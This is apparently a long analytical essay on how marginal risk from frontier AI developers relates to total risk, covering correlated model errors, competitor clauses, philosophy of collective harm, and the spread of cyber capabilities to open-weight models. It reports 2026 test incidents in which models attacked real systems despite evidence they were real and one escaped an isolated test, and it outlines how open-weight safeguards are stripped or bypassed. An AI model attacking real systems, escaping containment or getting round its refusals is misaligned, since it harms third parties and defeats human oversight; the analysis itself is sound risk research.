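Krueger also objects on moral grounds. He imagines a laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and asks whether its work becomes acceptable if another laboratory is just as careless. It does not, and marginal risk gives the same answer here because the accidents are independent. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21% chance between them, so the second laboratory's marginal risk is about ten percentage points, which is not negligible. A laboratory could dismiss its risk only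 if it compared its own carelessness with the other's, or if the two risks overlapped so much that the second added little.

Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies include their competitors' expected future systems in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

### When every developer is very dangerous

Krueger's post originally included a rough estimate that the marginal risk from one frontier developer should be between a tenth and a third of the total, because there are between three and ten such developers, depending on how one counts. He argued that if the total is an unacceptable risk of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

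A commenter replied with a counterexample. Suppose each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and there is only a 10% chance that its AI will be safe. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, so the chance of doom is 90% of that, or 89.28%. With only two developers, the chance of doom is 86.4%. The third developer adds 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Most of the danger is present with just one developer, which would produce a 72% chance of doom alone.

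Krueger accepted the correction and added, correctly, that his estimate works better when the risks are smaller. If each developer had a 1% chance of building such an AI instead of 80%, the third developer would add almost exactly a third of the total risk.

The commenter's example shows that marginal risk can be much lower than Krueger assumed, which makes it a worse guide to total risk. The three developers are identical, so each can claim that it adds only 2.88 points to the danger from the other two. Each adds so little because the developers are close to being substitutes, since a disaster caused by any one of them is enough. The three claims add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the actual total. An equal split of the kind Shapley proposed would assign each developer 29.76 points.

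Another commenter objected that people who work at AI companies don't usually defend themselves by saying they add little risk. According to the commenter, they believe their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an official concept, not anybody's personal reasons.

The commenter makes a different argument, which could be correct under the same model. Suppose the third developer has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, while the other two still have a 10% chance. If all three are equally likely to finish first, the third developer's arrival lowers the chance of doom from 86.4% to 76.1%, so its marginal risk is negative. But this depends on the developer being much safer than its rivals and on its arrival not making them hurry, and a developer that only claims to add little risk hasn't shown either.

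### Do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

Whether to treat the risks as independent or shared is partly an empirical question. If models from different companies fail in the same situations, the formula for independent accidents will overestimate the chance of at least one failure and underestimate the chance of many failures at once.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each question had three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The actual average was 60%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, random choice would have produced 13% agreement, and the average was 42%.

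Models tended to agree more when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. If this pattern has held, the leading models of 2026 may be more alike than the ones in the study.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random and independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. The independence formula can therefore be far off, although some of the agreement among the rankings presumably reflects real differences between applicants rather than shared mistakes.

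*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. It measured the correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, where 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. The average was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed the result.

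These results are only indirect evidence about catastrophic accidents. Models can agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken, and an exam doesn't test whether a model will obey its instructions. But the results make it hard to believe that models' errors are fully independent. They also cast doubt on whether a developer can get an independent check by having another company's model monitor its own. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct.

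The more alike two companies' models are, the more easily an attacker can misuse one in place of the other, and the less the attacker gains from combining them.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic announced its first cases on 30 July. OpenAI reported one on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery, and Meta's case was public by 7 August, when Semafor published *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google confirmed three breaches in September. These disclosures may not be strong evidence that the four developers independently lost control of their models.

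However, the same contractor, a security company called Irregular, had run all of these tests. The Business Times reports in *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* that Irregular confirmed the breaches were all part of the same issue. Constantin (2026) concludes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the pattern was largely one problem at one supplier.

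Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes two mistakes the company made in a simulation. It invented a business for AI models to attack without realising that the name matched a real internet domain, and it accidentally left internet access on. In a small fraction of runs, models from several developers mistook the real domain for part of the exercise and attacked it. Irregular does not think this reveals much about any particular model, because the domain had weak security and most frontier models could have broken in.

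Anthropic puts more of the blame on its own models. It agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet, but it also found that the models ignored or misread evidence that they were attacking real systems. Claude Mythos 5 kept going despite considerable evidence, while an unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic reran parts of that test, though, the research model usually continued. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

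The contractor's mistake therefore exposed every model to the same danger, but the outcome also depended on the model. Suppose a contractor has a 10% chance each year of making such a mistake, and each of four developers' models then has an independent 50% chance of causing harm. Each developer's annual risk is 5%. The chance that at least one model causes harm is 10% × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 9.4%, about half of what it would be if the four 5% risks were independent. But the chance that all four cause harm is 0.6%, a thousand times higher than if the risks were independent.

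A shared cause is at least easier to remove. When Irregular disabled the faulty test, it protected all its customers at once, which no single developer could have done by changing contractors.

Fixing Irregular's mistake would not have prevented two other incidents in 2026. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face in July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident during the British AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5.

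### How little a few incidents can establish

The number of incidents is unclear. Irregular treats the breaches in its tests as one issue. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, groups the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases together. Anthropic counts four incidents across seven test runs, the earliest in January, and Google reports three breaches of its own. A critic quoted by The Record accused Irregular of wordplay, because incidents with the same root cause can still be separate incidents.

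Both ways of counting are reasonable, depending on the question. Each organisation counts separately when measuring how many suffered a breach, but together they provide roughly one example for estimating how often contractors make this kind of mistake.

The involvement of all four companies' models is also weaker evidence that the models are similar than it seems, because four quite different models could all have had an incident simply from being tested so many times. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and that it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, a developer whose models went through 10,000 independent runs would have a 63% chance of at least one incident. With 30,000 runs, the chance would be 95%.

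The public record is also incomplete. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its first search covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but missed the transcripts that contained the fourth. Google told reporters it had not thought its breaches warranted public disclosure. Other developers may have had similar incidents without finding or announcing them.

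The 2026 incidents prove that one mistake at a supplier can affect four leading developers. They cannot show what fraction of the total risk comes from such mistakes, especially for catastrophes, which would be much rarer. Consider two developers that each have a 1% chance a year of a catastrophic accident. If their risks are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that ten years will pass without both having an accident in the same year. If their risks are completely shared, the chance is still 90%. A decade without a double accident is likely in both cases, so it would barely help anyone tell whether the risks are independent or shared.

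## Does one developer's caution matter if the capability is already available?

Suppose a developer learns that a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability as its own, but with much weaker safeguards. The developer might argue as follows:

1. Another model already gives people this ability, with less protection.
2. Weakening our safeguards would therefore barely change the total risk.
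3. A developer is responsible only for the change it makes to the total.
4. So it is acceptable for us to weaken our safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI justify their competitor clauses with roughly this argument. The first two claims are factual, and a developer would need evidence for them. The third is a moral claim that philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s.

### Is the other model really as dangerous?

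Williams and colleagues divide the factual question into three steps. The developer has to determine whether the other model has crossed a capability threshold, whether that model's safeguards are really weaker, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same.

The first premise is hard to establish because developers struggle to judge even their own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter level of protection before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the relevant threshold, even though it had full access to the model. A competitor would have had to rely mostly on published results, which can be incomplete, use different test methods or exaggerate what a model can do. Anthropic's 2025 clause also covered a competitor that was only on track to cross a threshold. The first premise would then be a forecast,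 because nobody could use the competitor's model yet.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Companies keep some of them confidential, and a model's answers don't reveal the rest. A tester who gets a dangerous answer from a chatbot cannot tell whether the company would have flagged the account later. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, such as filtering requests or training the model to refuse them. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they are unlikely to measure anyone else's well.

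If a developer is 80% sure of each of the three findings, and its possible mistakes are unrelated, it should be only 51% sure that all three are correct. Its mistakes may also be biased in one direction, since a company under competitive pressure has reasons to overestimate a rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

### Would attackers simply switch?

For deliberate misuse, the third step depends on what attackers would do if one developer turned them away. Williams and colleagues argue that, assuming the two models are equally capable, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

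Attackers may not know which model would help them most. Suppose again that ten groups a year attempt a difficult laboratory procedure, and that each has a 20% chance of success with an unguarded model and a 5% chance without one. A little-known developer offers an unguarded model. If all ten groups know about it, the expected number of successes is 2.0 a year, whatever a better-known developer does. If four of the groups know only the better-known developer's model, and its safeguards hold their chance of success to 5%, the expected number is 1.4. Removing those safeguards would raise it by 43%, to 2.0, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

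Publicity could make this condition true. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment helps the public hold it to account, but attackers could also learn from an announcement that a poorly protected model exists and which kind of attack it is useful for.

Switching between models is probably easy in most cases, according to Williams and colleagues. It can be harder to move from a closed model, which the company runs on its own computers, to an open-weight model that users may have to run themselves. An attacker who already uses one chatbot every day might never switch.

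The third condition fails whenever attackers can do more with two models together than with either alone, as in the two-step attack in the previous section.

The argument is more convincing for protecting weights against theft, where Google DeepMind's clause compares a model with publicly available ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to permit this comparison for security measures when the other model is open. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits the comparison for safety measures, such as refusals.

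### Accidents and loss of control

The argument that a capability is already available is much weaker for harms that nobody intends. Someone who gets dangerous health advice from a chatbot was not looking for the least protected model on the market, so the risk depends on how many people use each model and how well its developer protects them.

Suppose strong safeguards reduce the rate of serious accidents from one per million users a year to one per ten million. A competitor with weak safeguards and 100 million users has about 100 serious accidents a year, and a second developer with strong safeguards and 300 million users has about 30. If the second developer copies the competitor's weak safeguards, its own figure rises to 300 and the total rises from 130 to 400. The second developer can prevent those 270 additional accidents by keeping its strong safeguards, even if the competitor's remain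 weak.

Strict safeguards could annoy users and drive them to the riskier product, as the second developer might reply, but all 300 million would have to leave to cancel the safeguards' benefit. The total would then be 400, the same as if the developer had weakened its safeguards. If 30 million left, the total would rise from 130 to 157.

Williams and colleagues give similar examples, including models that worsen users' mental health or assist suicide attempts. They think structural risks, which come from how AI reshapes institutions and incentives, might also grow with each additional risky deployment.

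The risk of losing control depends more on the number of dangerous systems than on the number of users. A second poorly controlled model could therefore nearly double the risk, unless both models were likely to fail for the same reason. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models could interact, for instance by exchanging code and strategies. One developer's containment still reduces the risk when a competitor fails to contain its model, unless the competitor's model is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

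A competitor's weak protection against one kind of harm is no reason to relax protection against every kind. The argument that attackers will use another company's model is relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, but it has little to do with whether a company can control a model that improves itself, which OpenAI's clause also covers.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if weakening its safeguards would change very little, the developer still has to rely on the third premise, that it is responsible only for the change it makes. This is close to what philosophers call the inefficacy argument. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, summarises it as the claim that if one act makes no difference to the outcome, the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from the act. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls the broader puzzle the problem of collective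 impact.

The philosopher Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Glover observed that a contract killer or a guard at a gas chamber could give the same excuse, because someone else is always willing to take the job. Few people would accept it from them, yet Glover thought the excuse was very hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

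Glover distinguished the claim that an act makes *little* difference from the claim that it makes *no* difference. A developer that expects its weaker safeguards to "barely" change the risk is making the first claim, which is easier to answer.

### Small shares of a large harm

Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody. But the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover proposed a *principle of divisibility* to avoid the bandits' conclusion. If a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm.

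Derek Parfit developed the idea in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake, he argued, is to ignore effects that are too small for anyone to notice when they fall on very many people. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft from 1988, Parfit suggested imagining the same total harm concentrated on one person. He argued that spreading the harm out makes it no better, although it feels less serious.

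If weaker AI safeguards raised the yearly risk of death by one in a million for each of 100 million people, none of them would notice the increase. But the expected result would be a hundred extra deaths a year, and a company that knowingly caused a hundred deaths in one town could hardly call the harm negligible.

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch state to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. The state argued that the Netherlands produces a very small share of the world's emissions, so cutting them would make little difference. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence in its *Urgenda* judgment of December 2019 and upheld an order to reduce emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

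It reasoned that no reduction is negligible, because every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit before warming passes a dangerous level. It also reasoned that if one country could excuse itself by pointing to its small share or to other countries' inaction, every country could do the same.

The first reason applies to AI accidents, because each developer's accidents add to the total harm. It applies less well to misuse, because an attacker refused by one developer may find help elsewhere.

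The second reason resembles the question "What if everyone did that?" Glover doubted that this question could help an individual decide what to do. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argued that fully describing the act usually leads to the same answer as before. If every developer weakened its safeguards *whenever they had become pointless*, nothing would get worse. But a court makes rules for future cases as well as deciding the present one, so it has to consider what would happen if every defendant used the same excuse. *Urgenda* concerned a state's duties under European human rights law and doesn't bind AI companies, but a regulator deciding whether to allow competitor clauses would face much the same choice as the court.

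### Small chances of a large harm

A developer may think its safeguards are probably pointless but not be certain. Parfit said that another of the five mistakes is to ignore very small chances when the stakes are very high or people take the chance many times. His example was a nuclear engineer who ignores a one-in-a-million chance that a component will fail on a given day and cause a catastrophe. If a hundred reactors each had a thousand such components, people would run that risk a million times in ten days, and a catastrophe would probably happen fairly soon.

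Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its safeguards against biological misuse have become useless. If the developer is wrong, removing them would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Removing them would therefore cause an expected 10% × 1% × 1,000,000, or 1,000, deaths a year. The developer's claim that removing them would probably make no difference is true, but it is a bad reason to remove them.

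A developer that keeps its safeguards and later discovers that every attacker had an alternative may still have made the right decision. In a similar case described by Parfit, ten miners are trapped by rising water and are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save all ten.

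In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Kagan (2011) used expected value to argue that individual acts matter even when they seem not to. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises the reasoning with the example of a shop that orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 triggers a new order, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. Kagan argued that seemingly imperceptible harms work similarly, because if a thousand tiny steps leave someone noticeably worse off, at least one of them must have made a noticeable difference.

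Nefsky replied to Kagan in the same year that there doesn't always have to be such a step, because some boundaries are vague. A man can go bald one hair at a time without the loss of any particular hair making him bald. If no single act could cross the boundary, each act has no chance of making the difference, so its expected harm is zero however large the total harm is. *What Is the Point of Helping?* considers Nefsky's objection fatal to Kagan's approach, though it mentions that some philosophers accept the result and regard such cases as merely unfortunate.

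Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that even an appeal to expected consequences fails to show that individual choices matter in many of the usual cases. For example, a supply chain might have so much slack that one purchase has far less than a 1 in 25 chance of affecting an order for 25 chickens.

Nefsky's objection has little force for a biological attack, which either happens or doesn't. It is more relevant to gradual harms, such as declining trust in what people read. Budolfson's objection is a bigger problem for the claim that a developer's safeguards must matter. A developer's expected effect need not equal its share of the total, so someone has to estimate the chance that a given safeguard will stop an attack, and for some safeguards that chance may be tiny.

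### When one developer really changes nothing

If the chance is zero, neither divisibility nor expected value seems to help. In an example from Parfit's book, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. The harm is overdetermined, so the third premise would excuse them both, which Parfit called absurd. He concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that *together* harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, two developers would both act wrongly if they independently released unguarded models that were each sufficient for an attack.

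Parfit then defined the group that causes the harm as the smallest group of people who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This definition helps developers that use competitor clauses. In another of his cases, X has poisoned a man, who will die painfully within minutes. Y saves someone else's life by doing something that also kills the poisoned man at once, and does so because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit holds X alone responsible for the death and thinks Y acts rightly. A developer that weakens its safeguards only because a competitor has already made them useless resembles Y more than either of the two shooters.

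But Y saved a life, and he knew that nothing could save the poisoned man. A developer that weakens its safeguards may be gaining only time and money, and it can rarely be as sure that the harm is unavoidable. The competitor might improve its safeguards, or a government might force it to withdraw the model.

Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In the 1988 draft he argued that the effects of individual acts are enough to explain what each person should do, provided that people consider what they have reason to believe at the time. If a developer can keep a safeguard without giving anything up, doing so cannot make the outcome worse, and may improve it if other developers do the same. Even a slight chance that they will is then a sufficient reason to keep it. If keeping the safeguard requires a sacrifice, the chance has to be large enough to justify the sacrifice.

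The previous section's example has three interchangeable models, any one of which is enough to add five percentage points to the yearly risk of a major attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the other two developers will add safeguards. By adding its own, the first developer reduces the expected risk by half a percentage point (10% × 5), although the marginal effect today is zero.

In later work, Nefsky reaches a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. She argues that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it cannot make a difference to it, as long as the outcome could still fail to happen because there are too few such acts. Safeguards could help in this sense while a well-protected industry is still possible. Once an equally dangerous model is on thousands of private computers, safeguards may no longer help prevent the misuse it makes possible.

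The chance that others will act also depends on what the developer does. Glover thought the best reply to the weapons scientist was to point to the side effects of his choice. By refusing the job, he could make the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. This is a problem for Anthropic's 2025 clause, under which the company would lower its safeguards while urging the US government to regulate the risk. Officials might take the request more seriously from a company that had kept its safeguards.

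Glover called side effects that reinforce themselves *spirals*. For example, when people start selling a currency, confidence in it falls, so more people sell. Weakening safeguards could start a similar process, because each company that does it makes the next one look less unusual. Glover also argued that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

He admitted that side effects don't always favour refusal. An obscure scientist with a large family to support and no other prospects might be justified in taking the job, but someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could influence many more people by refusing. Leading AI developers are closer to Russell's position, since competitors and governments study their safety frameworks and sometimes borrow from them.

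### Effort that could do more good elsewhere

There is still a good case for dropping a safeguard that does nothing. A developer has a limited number of safety researchers, and working on a useless filter keeps them from working on something better. Williams and colleagues agree that it seems reasonable, at least intuitively, to ask why a company should invest in measures that don't make the world appreciably safer.

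Parfit gives an example of why you should help where you make a difference. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Four people are available without you, and you could save ten other people somewhere else on your own. If you join the four, each of you can claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners would have survived without you, and the ten others die.

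Suppose a developer's filter against biological misuse reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points, because nearly every attacker can use an equally capable model instead. If the same staff could reduce the chance of losing control of the company's own model by 0.1 percentage points, the developer should move them to that work. Keeping the filter only to avoid complicity would leave people in more danger. Glover made a similar criticism of people who refuse to take part in something bad no matter how much their refusal harms others.

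The competitor clauses allow more than this defence justifies. Parfit's rescuer leaves the platform to save ten people. If he went home instead, the miners would still survive, but he could not justify leaving by pointing to the ten people he might have saved. A developer that uses the savings to release its next model sooner is like the rescuer who goes home. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the company to spend what it saves on reducing other risks. Anthropic's came closer because it promised to press for regulation. The savings may also be smaller than they look, since Williams and colleagues point out that strong safeguards can attract customers and prepare a company for future laws.

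The defence that a capability is already available applies only to the safeguard that has stopped working, and only for the harm that safeguard was meant to prevent. If a competitor's model already helps people make a particular weapon, a developer may have a reason to put less effort into refusing questions about that weapon. That is no reason to stop monitoring its own model for signs of escape, or to help with a more dangerous weapon when the competitor's model cannot.

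The argument that a capability is already available cannot justify being the first to drop a safeguard. Parfit imagines people pouring water into a cart for wounded men in the desert. Someone who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add more, because it would overflow. Those who came earlier did have a reason, and they could not have excused themselves by predicting that others would fill the cart.

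The defence that a capability is already available holds only while that remains true. If the competitor offering it repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model, the developer's own safeguards become useful again, so the developer needs to keep checking for such changes and be able to restore its safeguards. It can turn a filter back on within hours, but it cannot recall copies of model weights it has published.

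## How does the spread of capabilities change the total risk?

New AI capabilities usually appear first at one or two leading developers, and others catch up within months. As a dangerous capability spreads, more developers can have accidents with it, and it becomes more likely that at least one of them will leave it unprotected. Yet each newcomer can say that its model adds little to what already exists. The total risk depends on how fast the capability spreads, by which route, and how well people prepare before attackers get it.

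### Routes from one developer to many

Capabilities spread partly because training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, as chips improve and better algorithms need less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this. The *access effect* is that more organisations can afford to reach a given level. The *performance effect* is that every organisation gets a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders can therefore keep discovering new capabilities first, even as their earlier ones spread to others.

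Suppose a dangerous capability costs $900 million to train at first, and the cost falls to a third each year. A developer that can spend $100 million will reach it after two years. By then, a leader that still spends $900 million gets nine times as much out of its budget and has moved on. The follower's delay is:

delay in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost) = log 9 ÷ log 3 = 2

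If neither budget changes, the follower will always be two years behind. Someone who only compares the two developers will see the same gap every year, but the follower's models will keep improving and eventually pass any fixed level of danger.

The next table continues the example. It assumes that the number of developers with the capability triples each year, and that each developer has an independent 1% chance a year of a catastrophic accident and a 5% chance of leaving the capability unprotected, by choice or through theft.

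| Years since the first model | Training cost | Developers with the capability | Chance of at least one accident that year | Chance that at least one developer has left it unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900 million | 2 | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| 1 | $300 million | 6 | 5.9% | 26.5% |
| 2 | $100 million | 18 | 16.5% | 60.3% |
| 3 | $33 million | 54 | 41.9% | 93.7% |

No developer in the table becomes less careful. The actual number of developers would probably grow more slowly than the table shows, since many organisations that could afford to train such a model have no reason to. The last column matters most for misuse, because attackers may need only one unprotected model.

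Followers can also save money by training on a leader's outputs, which is called distillation. They send a leading model many questions and train their own model to give similar answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trails the leading American models so widely at writing cyberattacks. That would make sense if the American models refused to write attack code, because followers would then have no examples of it to learn from. If so, a leader's safeguards slow the spread of a capability as well as its misuse, which is another reason for a leader to keep them.

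Publishing research lowers everyone's costs at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and later described its methods in the journal *Nature*. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

A thief who copies a model's weights immediately gets its full capability, without paying for training and without the developer monitoring how it is used. One theft adds only one new holder unless the thief sells or publishes the copy, whereas open release makes the weights available to everyone.

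### What open release changes

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban users, and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. Copies can then run on private computers that nobody monitors.

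The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but users can undo this training. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI published in November 2026, reviews the evidence. A small number of harmful training examples can remove a model's refusals, and an attacker can get the model to write the examples. Some developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

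Most attackers don't need to know how to strip a model's safeguards, because once a skilled team has done so and published the result, anyone can download it. Even without a stripped version, AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of one hacking task by asking again. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 resisted some manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but said that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

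The most durable protection seems to be leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Concordia AI and Z.AI cite studies in which models trained this way resisted tampering much better and did no worse at unrelated tasks. However, a user can supply the missing information later, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine. Filtering is also probably less useful against cyberattacks than against biological misuse, because finding a security flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it.

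The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Concordia AI and Z.AI expect misuse of them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But attackers can avoid buying hardware by paying developers to run models for them, though the developers could in principle monitor what they do. At the prices AISI collected, one long attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers who want privacy may not have to wait long to run similarly capable models at home. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year.

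### The case for releasing weights

Open-weight models have benefits, which AISI acknowledges in the same analysis that warns of irreversible misuse. Hospitals and banks can run the models without sending private data to another company. Safety researchers can study a model's internal workings, which they often cannot do through a chat window, and outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model. Small companies can build products without paying or depending on a few large AI developers, and people can adapt the models to languages those developers neglect.

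Most of these are benefits to weigh against the risk, but help for defenders could lower the risk itself. Security teams can run an open-weight model on their own systems, adapt it, and use it to look for flaws before attackers find them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. The article also includes a reply from Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI, who thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders.

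Papadatos's point seems right for organisations that are slow to change. An attacker needs to find only one flaw and can start on the day of release, while a hospital may take months to replace an old system. Defenders would benefit more if they got the model first. Z.AI did something like this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, when it gave the model to selected security partners, then widened access, and published the weights last.

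### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. It said this was about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by four to seven months. It tested only cyber skills and warned against drawing conclusions about anything else, so the figures don't show the lag in biology. In its earlier tests of models from 2025, the lag was six to ten months. It is unclear whether the gap is still closing, because Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

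Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when progress is fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader could handle tasks about a third to a half as long. The difference in ability could grow even if the lag stayed the same, and defenders would have no more time than before.

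Some tests find a smaller difference. In two tests by the company Vals, which had models attack simulated corporate networks, an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average and an OpenAI model available only to trusted partners completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*.

### One attack, from April to December 2026

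AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" gives a more concrete picture of how a capability spreads. A model starts with access to a corporate network of about twenty machines and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about twenty hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in the spring of 2026. AISI tested it on the network in April. By mid-May, it had succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in three of ten. By July, four publicly available closed models had finished, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

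*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that Kimi K3 also completed the attack, in one of ten attempts. Moonshot had not published the model's weights at the time of the test, but TechInformed reports that it did so later. The capability therefore reached an open-weight model about three months after AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview.

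Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the leaders. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. A separate test used 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which the strongest models did in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 did in none. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 solved challenges that GLM-5.2 had failed to solve, but it had no confirmed successes on Irregular's hardest set.

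A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. But the true rate is very uncertain, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with anything from about 0.3% to 45%. Someone at a real company might also notice the failed attempts, whereas AISI's network had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

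By the end of the year the leaders were far ahead again. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a much better protected simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, had failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* explains that AISI had not planted a route into this network for the models to find. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

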